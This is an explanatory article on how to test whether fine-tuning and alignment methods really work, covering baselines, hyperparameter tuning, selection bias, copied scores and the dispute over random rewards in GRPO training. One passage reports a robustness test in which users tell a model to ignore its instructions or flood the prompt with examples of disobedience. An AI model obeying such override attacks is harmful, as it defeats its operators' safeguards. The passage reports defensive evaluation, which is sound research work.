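# Testing whether a fine-tuning or alignment method works: baselines, tuning and statistical power

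## What a reported gain claims, and what else can produce it

Fine-tuning takes a machine-learning model that has already been trained on a large, general body of data and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples. A language model that has learned to predict the next word in text can be fine-tuned to solve maths problems, write code or follow instructions. Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, which might mean refusing requests to help with a crime while still answering innocent questions that sound similar. A typical paper on a new method for either reports that the method beats an older one by some number of points on a standard test. A better method can produce such a gain, but so can several other things, most of which are hard to see in the finished table.

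Four methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it to avoid the usual procedure of fitting a separate reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and then training the language model towards high scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, and rewards only correct answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named RLVR and applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order to build a family of openly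 published models.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) combines with any of these, because it concerns which weights training changes. A layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *U* and *V*, so that the layer's output becomes

*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*) *UVx*

Here *r*, the rank, is the small dimension that *U* and *V* share, and α sets the scale of the addition. Training changes only *U* and *V*, and *U* starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the original. *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3.

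### The terms of a comparison

The starting model is the model before the training under study. The baseline is whatever a paper compares its new method with. This is sometimes the starting model, but more often it is an established method applied to the same starting model.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, causes the most trouble. LoRA adds the rank and α, and DPO adds a coefficient that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try for a method, or the compute they use to try them.

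A score that was used to choose a setting is no longer a fair measure of the result, so researchers keep a validation set for choosing settings and a separate test set for the final score. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, apply this rule strictly and disqualify any data used for a modelling decision from serving as test data. Lambert and colleagues followed the rule by dividing their benchmarks into a development group and an "unseen" group, whose scores they did not look at while they built their models. The unseen group covered every skill they cared about except safety, which is an unfortunate gap for anyone interested in alignment.

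A run is one complete training of a model. Some choices in a run are random, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. The seed is the number that fixes these choices. Changing only the seed produces a different model with a somewhat different score.

### What "B beats A" is supposed to mean

Suppose a paper compares an established alignment method, A, with a new one, B. The researchers train one model with each method, beginning from the same starting model. They then give each trained model 300 test prompts and count the harmful answers. The model trained with A gives 36 (12%), and the model trained with B gives 24 (8%).

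Taken literally, this result describes only two particular models on 300 particular prompts. Most readers want to know whether B would still win if someone trained both methods again with new seeds, tuned them equally well, and tested them on new prompts of the same kind.

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions about whether an algorithm is "better". Researchers proposing an algorithm usually ask whether it can outperform others on certain tasks. Someone with a new problem and little compute would rather know which algorithm does well across many tasks with little or no tuning. A method that performs very well after 500 tuning trials but poorly at its default settings could win on the first question and lose badly on the second. The paper's extreme example is an algorithm that counts every one of its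 weights as a hyperparameter. It would look optimal as soon as tuning found the right weights, although the tuning had done all the learning.

They also object to the standard procedure, in which researchers tune a method, rerun the best setting with several seeds and report the average with an error bar. The error bar reflects variation across seeds but not chance variation in the tuning, so someone who repeated the whole procedure, including the tuning, could get an average outside it.

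### Five parts of a gap

It helps to write the gap in a results table as a sum:

observed gap = effect of the method + error in measuring the baseline + difference in tuning + selection bias + noise

The claim is about the effect of the method, which is the difference in average score between two equally well-tuned methods, over all seeds and all test items of the same kind. Each of the other four parts can be positive or negative. Because the parts interact and no single experiment yields five separate numbers, the sum is only a way to keep track of the parts. It still helps in checking which of them a given design has kept near zero.

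An error in measuring the baseline makes the reported score for A differ from the score A really earns. Researchers may have copied the score from a paper that used other prompts, or made a mistake in writing their own version of A. Scores can vary widely between implementations of the same method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) took three public implementations of one standard algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), gave them the same hyperparameters, and trained each to make a simulated robot run. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A new algorithm scoring 1,000 would beat two of these baselines and lose to the third.

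A difference in tuning arises when B runs at settings that suit it and A runs at settings that don't. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of school-level maths problems, against 52.82 for plain LoRA, when both were trained at a very low learning rate of one millionth. LoRA-GA begins training with gradients about 100 times larger, so it still learns at a rate that is too low for plain LoRA. A higher learning rate makes up for plain LoRA's smaller gradients, and the study found that the gains of such variants frequently disappear once the search over settings is wide enough.

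Selection bias enters when researchers produce several results and report the best, because the best result is partly due to luck. If repeated runs follow a bell curve, the top one of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one of ten about 1.5. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known codebases included routines for finding the best random seed. Choosing the best run is sensible when releasing a model for people to use. Lambert and colleagues did this with their 70-billion-parameter SFT model, which they trained with three seeds, getting average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. In a comparison of methods, the same choice would favor whichever method had more attempts.

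The remaining source of an apparent gain is noise, which combines run-to-run noise, the spread between training runs that differ only in their seeds, with sampling error, which comes from testing on a limited number of items. Unlike the three biases, noise averages out with more runs and more prompts. A thousand runs of a badly tuned baseline would estimate its performance precisely but would not correct the bias from poor tuning.

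In the invented example, we can't tell from "12% to 8% on 300 prompts" whether the researchers trained A themselves, or whether both figures came from the same prompts and the same judge of harmfulness. A's learning rate may have come from an older paper, while the researchers tried twenty for B. B's reported run may have been the only one or the best of several, and they may have already used the 300 prompts to choose B's settings. The counts allow a rough estimate of the sampling error, but one run per method can't show how much the results vary between runs.

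So the method could be responsible for the whole four-point gain, or for none of it if two points came from A's poor learning rate, one from picking B's best seed and one from luck. The true effect could even be larger than four points if chance favoured A. Readers can't tell from the report which of these is the case.

### Three early re-evaluations

The worry is older than the fine-tuning of large language models. Around 2017, researchers in three fields repeated published comparisons under tighter control and found that much of the reported progress shrank or became uncertain.

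Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared architectures for predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means that the model predicts about as well as a uniform guess among 60 words, so lower is better. On a standard corpus, the Penn Treebank, a newer design called the recurrent highway network had a published perplexity of 65.4, while the best earlier figure they list for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, was 69.0. Melis and colleagues then gave both designs the same automatic hyperparameter search and the same number of parameters. The recurrent highway network improved to 62.2 and the LSTM to 58.3. The LSTM had been 3.6 behind and was now 3.9 ahead, well above the 1.0 that they judged a robust difference after retraining with new seeds.

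Melis and colleagues explained the result by saying that the newer design's developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They acknowledge that their own set-up might favour the LSTM, and part of the LSTM's improvement came from better regularisation (techniques that stop a model from memorising its training data) as well as from the search. On a third dataset, the two designs performed almost equally. The safest reading is that the published ranking depended on how much tuning each design had received.

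*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison of seven variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training a generator against a second network that distinguishes its output from real pictures. For each variant and dataset, the study tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds. The ranking changed with the dataset. WGAN-GP had a lower average error score than the older non-saturating GAN on photographs of faces (30.0 against 55.0), but a higher one on handwritten digits (20.3 against 6.8). A "bad" variant with a large tuning budget could also overtake a "good" one with a small budget.

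Lucic and colleagues reported no evidence that any variant consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN. In their results, however, the Wasserstein GAN had a lower average error than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, by a trivial 0.1 on digits and by almost 14 on faces. The study is stronger evidence that rankings depend on budget and dataset than that all the variants are equal.

Random seeds alone can produce an apparent gain between identical methods. In deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Henderson and colleagues ran the algorithm TRPO ten times on the same simulated robot with identical hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the group averages as if they came from different algorithms. The difference was statistically significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

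This demonstration shows that a false difference can arise, but not how often, because the published comparison is only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Using five runs was normal at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

The pattern has since appeared in fine-tuning. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared plain LoRA with nine later variants, several of which had reported large gains. The PiSSA paper, for example, claimed around 10% on school-level maths. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on maths with all ten methods, over learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude, and averaged three runs at each setting. At their best settings, the ten methods scored within 0.84 points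 of each other. PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of plain LoRA's, so comparing the two at a single rate would have handicapped at least one of them.

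## Choosing the baseline

A claim that a new method works usually needs several baselines, because each one rules out a different rival explanation. Lee and colleagues could tell that nine LoRA variants add little because they trained plain LoRA alongside them. But their comparison can't show whether the model needed training at all, since a well-written prompt might have raised its maths scores just as much, or whether an unrelated method would have beaten all ten LoRA methods.

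### Five comparisons

The simplest baseline is the starting model with a good prompt or a few worked examples. If it matches the trained model, training has only brought out behaviour that users could have asked for. The prompt is worth real effort. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of pushing a model towards a given concept, and used both a fixed instruction and a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. In the invented example, the researchers could tell the starting model to decline harmful requests and then give it the same 300 prompts. If the prompted model also gave harmful answers 8% of the time, the result would be no reason to train with B.

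Papers often introduce a new method with new data, and good data can produce most of the improvement. A baseline trained on the same data with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tests for this. If the new method's training set contains hundreds of careful refusals, a model that learns to imitate them may become about as safe as one trained with the new method.

If B modifies an existing method, the researchers also need the standard form of that method as a baseline, run with the same code and data so that only the modification differs. Otherwise B can beat SFT comfortably even if the modification contributes nothing.

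A less common control keeps the training but removes the information in it. For a method that learns from preferences, researchers can choose at random which answer in each pair counts as preferred. Any remaining gain must come from something other than the preferences, such as practice with the answer format. In RLVR, researchers can reward answers at random. Yang and colleagues built such a control for a technique that takes the difference between a model's average internal state on texts with a concept and its average on texts without it. They shuffled the texts between the two groups before taking the difference.

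Someone deciding which method to use also needs a comparison with the best existing method for the job, whatever kind it is. Researchers tend to compare methods of the same kind, but even the best of these can do worse than a prompt.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, put several of these comparisons side by side. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. It also clips its updates, which keeps any single step from moving the model far. Their simplified version, RGRA, keeps the group average and drops the clipping. They trained small models on 1,800 school-level maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The accuracies for one model with 1.5 billion parameters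 were:

| Training | GSM8K test (%) | Average of five maths tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.1 | 32.8 |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K | 63.8 | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best answers | 67.0 | 36.0 |
| GRPO | 71.0 | 37.3 |
| RGRA | 72.7 | 38.3 |

On GSM8K, RGRA scores 11.6 points above the starting model, 8.9 above fine-tuning, and 1.7 above GRPO, the method it modifies. Only the comparison with GRPO tests the effect of removing clipping. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, and on two Chinese maths tests RGRA did better than GRPO with two models and worse with the third. The results suggest that clipping contributed little here, but they don't show that RGRA is the better algorithm. The group average seems to matter more, since when Carrino and colleagues removed that as well, the average score across five tests fell to 30.9, below the starting model's.

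Fine-tuning lowered the average score on the five tests, so a paper that compared its method only with the fine-tuned model would report a gain of 10.6 points. The gain over the starting model is 5.5 points.

Even the starting model's score can be reported incorrectly. Carrino and colleagues give a starting average of 13.4 for a second model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, but the five scores beside it average 17.2. Leaving one score, 18.9, out of the sum and still dividing by five gives 13.4. GRPO's gain on that model is therefore 2.9 points, not the 6.7 implied by the printed averages.

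### Matching data, compute and attempts

A fair comparison gives both methods the same resources, but equalising one resource often makes another unequal. Carrino and colleagues used the same problems for GRPO and for fine-tuning. But GRPO generated eight answers to each problem, while fine-tuning only used an existing solution, so GRPO took far more compute. Fine-tuning could run until the compute was equal, but the model would then train on the same 1,800 solutions many more times and might start to memorise them. Preference methods raise a similar difficulty because they train on two answers to each prompt, where SFT trains on one, so with equal numbers of prompts they process about twice as much text.

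Matching the number of tuning trials can also conflict with matching compute. Fifty trials of a method that trains in a minute use less compute than one trial of a method that takes a day. Giving both methods the same number of trials would therefore give the slow one much more compute, while equalizing compute would leave it with almost no tuning.

The baseline and the new method should get the same amount of whichever resource the claim concerns. That means matching data if the method is supposed to learn from few examples, or compute if it is supposed to need little compute. The paper should then report the other resources each one used. If a difference is unavoidable, it is safer to give the baseline more, because extra resources then can't explain a win for the new method.

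*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple baseline can match more complex recipes for training small models to reason. Researchers had been adding training stages, schedules that varied the settings, and penalties on long answers. He and colleagues instead ran ordinary GRPO in one stage with fixed settings, on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Across nine maths tests, the first model averaged 54.87%, against 53.08% for ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe that started from the same model. The second averaged 64.32%, against 63.81% for QuestA, which adds partial solutions to training questions as hints.

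The simple recipe took more training steps than ProRL-V2 (4,380 compared with 3,450) but generated fewer answers per problem (eight compared with 16 to 32). He and colleagues estimate that the simple recipe used 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and ProRL-V2 used 280 billion. That estimate assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half of the problems it sampled as too easy or too hard. Without that assumption, the two budgets are about equal, and He and colleagues say that their compute would still be "comparable or even lower". The recipes also used different training data.

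So the study compares whole recipes. It is good evidence that the extra techniques weren't needed to reach these scores, but it doesn't show that any particular one is useless. He and colleagues did test two additions to their own recipe. Penalising overlong answers lowered the score on a competition maths test from about 55% to 50%, and also using a more lenient answer checker lowered it to 45%.

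*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and drops reinforcement learning. The method fine-tunes a model on its own answers, contrasting good ones with bad ones, and only at points where the model is unsure how to continue. The paper reports that this matches or exceeds RL-trained models on maths with orders of magnitude less compute and data. If the result holds up, new RLVR methods for maths will need a baseline like this. All three studies concern maths, where answers are easy to check, so they may be a poor guide to training on vaguer goals such as harmlessness.

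### Cheap baselines on published graph tasks

Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, tested a whole group of published claims against inexpensive baselines. The task is to classify items that carry text and are linked in a network, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Many recent systems, loosely called GraphLLMs, use large language models for this and report record accuracy. The study took 24 tasks from three papers and ran four baselines on them:

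| Baseline | Median gap to the best published LLM result (points) | Tasks within 3 points or better (of 24) | Significantly worse / better (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, weighted by how distinctive each word is, with a linear classifier | 5.5 | 3 | 17 / 1 |
| The same, adding the words of linked items | 3.0 | 12 | 16 / 0 |
| Correct & Smooth: word-count predictions, adjusted using the labels and predictions of linked items | 2.3 | 15 | 12 / 1 |
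| A small neural network on text summaries from an untouched language model | 2.8 | 12 | 10 / 1 |

An automatic search over each baseline's settings was allowed 50 trials and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, without using the test scores. Podstawski also judged each baseline separately, because taking the best of the four on every task would have favoured the baselines. The LLM-based methods did have a similar advantage, because the figure used for them was the highest average that the original paper reported for any of them.

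For a valid comparison, the baselines had to train and test on the same items as the published systems. Two of the three sets of tasks came with files listing the training, validation and test items. For the third, Podstawski rebuilt the split from the released code and its random seeds, so the items are probably, but not certainly, identical. Podstawski left out one further task because its split couldn't be reconstructed from the code.

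The published gains held up on some datasets but not others. On a set of Amazon products, the best LLM-based method scored 52.3%, while plain word counts scored 55.2%. On data from Reddit, the LLM-based methods beat Correct & Smooth by more than ten points. Correct & Smooth came within three points of the LLM-based result on 15 of the 24 tasks, yet the LLM-based result was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where a test was possible. Both can be true because a two-point gap can be statistically significant and still be a small improvement for a much more expensive system.

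The main limitation is that Podstawski didn't re-run the proposed methods. The study compares new runs of the baselines with published scores, so it tests the published claims but doesn't show how the GraphLLMs would perform with the same 50 trials. Some published scores may also be too high, because the released code for several such systems chose settings using test results. There is less reason to doubt the baseline scores, because the code used to produce them also reproduced published scores for two standard graph methods to within half a point.

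Reading other groups' code also turned up a baseline that was probably broken. Petkar and colleagues (2026) reported that models using only the text reached about 29% accuracy on Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers, and concluded that the citation links were enough. Their released code took the texts from one file and the labels from another that listed the papers in a different order. Podstawski trained a word-count classifier on the mismatched data and got 29.1%. With the texts and labels matched correctly, it got 80.9%. It isn't certain that this code produced the published figure, but the similar accuracy on the mismatched data strongly suggests it did.

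### AxBench: steering against prompting

Activation steering controls a model without changing its weights, by altering its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it generates text. One source of steering directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and turning the feature up should make the model talk about bridges. Safety researchers hoped such methods would give finer and more transparent control than prompts or fine-tuning, but earlier benchmarks covered only a few methods on a small scale.

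Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts from SAE feature labels for each of four settings, which were two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a method had to make the model answer ordinary instructions while working the concept in. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for relevance to the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

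score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model produce incoherent text about bridges. Steering also requires choosing a strength. For each concept, the benchmark tries 14 strengths, picks the one that does best on five instructions, and scores it on five others.

Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. LoRA scored 0.615. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but Wu, Arora and colleagues had the resources to run it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. The best steering method, their own ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, and SAEs scored 0.165.

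The other methods had 144 labelled examples per concept and the SAEs had none, so Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested a version of the SAE method that used those examples to choose its feature. It did no better at steering (0.157). On a separate task, recognising whether a text contains the concept, the examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.914.

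Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. Wu, Arora and colleagues had already conceded that poor automatic labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using the tags people attach to Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

The rebuttal is weaker than it looks. The LoRA score comes from the old labels, and prompting also scored higher with the new ones, which suggests that they are easier targets. The procedure also keeps only the features that best match a tag, whereas AxBench fixes the concept first and tests every method on it. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting is hard to beat, but prompting should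 still be included because anyone who could steer the model could also prompt it.

Some of the same researchers gave a stronger response in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RePS, a training objective that learns from pairs of answers with and without the concept. They gave every combination of objective and steering method the same tuning budget, 72 runs on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. With RePS, a simple steering vector beat prompting in one of the two settings on the smallest model (0.756 against 0.698). Prompting scored higher on the 9-billion-parameter model (1.075 against 0.892, the vector's better result) and on a 27-billion-parameter model (1.547 against 1.269).

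Yang and colleagues have since compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures covering side effects such as lost knowledge and weaker safety behaviour. On both models they tested, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

### Scores copied from earlier papers

Rerunning every baseline takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy scores from earlier papers. A copied score depends on the old paper's prompts, software and tuning. If the new experiment improves any of these, the comparison overstates the new method's benefit.

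The RePS results show how much the baseline can matter. In one setting on the 9-billion-parameter model, AxBench's steering vector trained to imitate example answers scored 0.024. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a very similar vector with their larger search, varying the steering strength during training, and it scored 0.788. RePS scored 0.892. It would appear to gain 0.868 over the old baseline, but it gains 0.104 over the new one.

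Using a copied score as the baseline can also reverse a result. In the same setting, Wu, Yu and colleagues applied RePS to LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that learns small edits to activations, and got 0.757. That is higher than the 0.722 they got by running LoReFT with the ordinary objective, but lower than the 0.777 copied from AxBench. Readers can see this reversal only because the paper reports both baseline scores and marks the copied one.

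Many papers are less open about copying baseline scores. Podstawski found that in one part of the results table for KCoT, a GraphLLM method, all 32 baseline scores were identical to those in an earlier paper, and found no statement that they came from there. Different papers can also report very different scores for the same method on the same data split. GraphGPT, another GraphLLM method, scores 94.23% on a set of medical papers in KCoT's table but 81.76% in a different paper. A new method scoring 88% would beat GraphGPT by about six points or lose by about six, depending on which figure its developers copied. Both figures could be correct, because the two papers may have used different text features.

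Researchers who re-run a baseline usually want their own method to beat it, which can bias the comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the standard methods' performance was under-reported. The best protection is to re-run the baseline and print the published score next to the re-run score. If the re-run score is clearly lower, the researchers should find out why before claiming that their method is better. Podstawski recommends copying a published score only when the data split, features and tuning all match, and marking every copied number.

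### What a method may claim before it wins

Requiring every new method to beat the best baseline would be too strict. A new method may lose at first only because established ones have had years of tuning, and it may also be useful for something else. *Position* (2025), which defends SAEs, accepts that they may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but argues that their strength is discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. AxBench supplies the concepts in advance, so it has little bearing on that argument. Supporting the argument would require comparing SAEs with other ways of discovering concepts.

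A paper in this position can claim that its method improves on the standard form under matched conditions, as RePS does over the ordinary training objective. It can also claim a specific advantage measured against the strongest baseline. Wu, Yu and colleagues used steering to suppress 20 kinds of content while users told the model to ignore its instructions. On the 27-billion-parameter model, steering with RePS scored 0.734, and prompting scored at most 0.275. Prompting suppressed content better when there was no attack. Under a different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of disobedience, an instruction placed after the user's question did about as well as steering. These results support the claim that steering is more robust than prompting to one kind of attack.

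A paper whose method loses to a stronger baseline can't leave that baseline out of its table, or blur the difference with a word like "competitive". Wu, Arora and colleagues use that word for ReFT-r1. It is fair for one setting on the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. It is not fair for the larger model, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 in the two settings and prompting scored more than 1.07 in both. In the invented example, suppose a good prompt alone reduced harmful answers to 6%. B's developers could still report an improvement over A, from 12% to 8%, but they couldn't recommend B as the way to make the model safer unless it worked somewhere the prompt failed.

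## Measuring the model before and after training on the same terms

When a paper claims that training gave a model a new ability, the most important baseline is the starting model's own score. That score depends on the test settings as well as the model. If the settings suit the trained model better, part of the reported gain comes from the test.

### Settings that lower a starting score

In a typical maths test, a script puts each problem into a prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Many of these programs look only for an answer boxed with a typesetting command, so a model that solves the problem but gives its answer in an ordinary sentence may get no credit.

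Suppose a starting model solves 60% of the problems but boxes its answer only 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. If the grader accepts only boxed answers, the model scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Training that taught it only to box every answer would raise the score to 60%, and the paper would report a 12-point improvement in maths. RLVR is especially prone to this because a program similar to the grader gives out the rewards during training, so learning the format increases the reward immediately.

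Other features of the prompt also affect scores. Chat models are trained with a template, markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins, and they tend to do worse without it. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may do better without one. Some tests put a few worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot"), which also shows the model what format to use, while others give only the problem ("zero-shot").

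Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and some models do worse this way. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. The script also limits the output length. A model that reasons at length may hit the limit before it answers, so training that only shortens its reasoning can raise its score.

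Researchers also choose how many attempts a model gets. The usual measure, pass@1, is accuracy on a single attempt. Under pass@*k*, a model gets credit if any of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem would solve it within five attempts 67% of the time. Comparing a trained model's pass@5 with a starting model's pass@1 would therefore show a large gain even if the two models were identical. By contrast, the average accuracy of *k* single attempts, written avg@*k*, has the same expected value as pass@1 and is just less noisy.

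These settings also affect alignment tests. In the invented example, a short output limit could cut off A's answers before they reached the harmful part, while B's model might reach it sooner. Raising the limit could then change the 12% and the 8% by different amounts.

### Seven papers against published starting scores

In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that language models got better at reasoning with little or no outside feedback. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including several of these, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's scores for the model before training with scores from the developers of Qwen, the family of open models that much of this research uses, or from a standardised re-evaluation, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert,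 Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the seven papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In "quite a few cases", the trained model scored lower than the properly measured starting model.

The suspected causes were mostly the settings above. According to a second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, one paper rewarded a model for being confident, then tested it on school-level maths in a format that the starting model couldn't follow. With the usual boxed format, the starting model scored higher than the trained one. INTUITOR, which also rewards the model's own certainty, did not beat its starting model's official few-shot score. Some of the other papers used temperatures of 0 or 0.1.

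Correcting a starting score that was too low can shrink the reported gain without eliminating it. One of the seven papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 51.7%. Using their starting score reduces the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9, which is still large.

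The main weakness of this critique is that Chandak and colleagues compared published scores instead of running the models themselves. Some of the official Qwen scores are few-shot, while many scores for the trained models are zero-shot, and they concede that this is "not fully fair". They argue that training that really improves reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples, which require no training. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't measure the gain under equal conditions. A better test set-up might add 15 points to the trained model too, leaving the gain intact. If training had mainly taught the format, the better set-up would help only the starting model and the gain would vanish. Distinguishing these cases requires running both models through the same test. The critique therefore shows that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, but not that their methods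 don't work.

### The dispute over random rewards

The best-known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model. It replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. One rewarded any answer that contained a box. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution. The most extreme rewarded each answer with probability one half, regardless of its content.

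The table shows their results on MATH-500. Each final score is the reported starting score plus the reported gain. The last column compares these final scores with Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurement of the starting model.

| What earned a reward | Final score (%) | Gain over the reported start of 49.4 | Difference from a start of 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
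| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing (random) | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards produce almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards with the reported starting score, but less than half with the higher one. Rewarding boxes produces no gain with the higher starting score. The last column mixes two test set-ups, so its entries are only rough.

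The higher starting score looks credible. Two other papers, on the methods Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model on MATH-500. Qwen's developers reported 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt, but they used the full MATH test, so that score isn't directly comparable.

Shao and colleagues' own experiments also show how much the prompt matters. Making the starting model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text raised the original score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. The placeholder text beat every established prompt they tried, including the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used. Shao and colleagues maintain that their findings about rewards hold across several prompts.

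That rebuts the charge that the whole effect came from one bad prompt. It doesn't show that training was necessary, since nonsense text alone brought the starting model within two points of the model trained on random rewards. But the two sides disagree less than it seems. Shao and colleagues argued that training on random rewards brings out abilities the model already has, not that it teaches maths, and they warned other researchers not to rely on Qwen models alone. A February 2026 revision of their paper keeps the 21.4- and 29.1-point gains but adds that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

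### Why random rewards change a model at all

A badly measured starting score can exaggerate a gain, but it can't explain why a model trained on random rewards improves on the same test. If the rewards are unrelated to the answers, the updates they produce should cancel out on average.

The revised paper blames GRPO's clipping. For each answer, GRPO computes an advantage *Â*, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let *R* be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. GRPO then maximises

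min( *RÂ*, clip(*R*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Â* )

where clip() holds *R* between the two limits and ε was 0.2. When an answer has a positive advantage, its tokens get no further push once their probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Under random rewards the pushes up and down would otherwise balance, and this asymmetry leaves a small net push towards whatever the model already tends to do.

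Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a useful habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on any of the weak or random rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. Across all the rewards tested, including correct ones, 58.3% of the average gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Llama and OLMo models, which don't have this habit, mostly performed about the same or worse after training on random rewards.

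Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways, and the gain from random rewards was no longer reliable. The result is hard to interpret, because two of the ways changed the batch size and so made one-eighth as many updates, which might have prevented any change. The third was very unstable, and some of its runs improved anyway.

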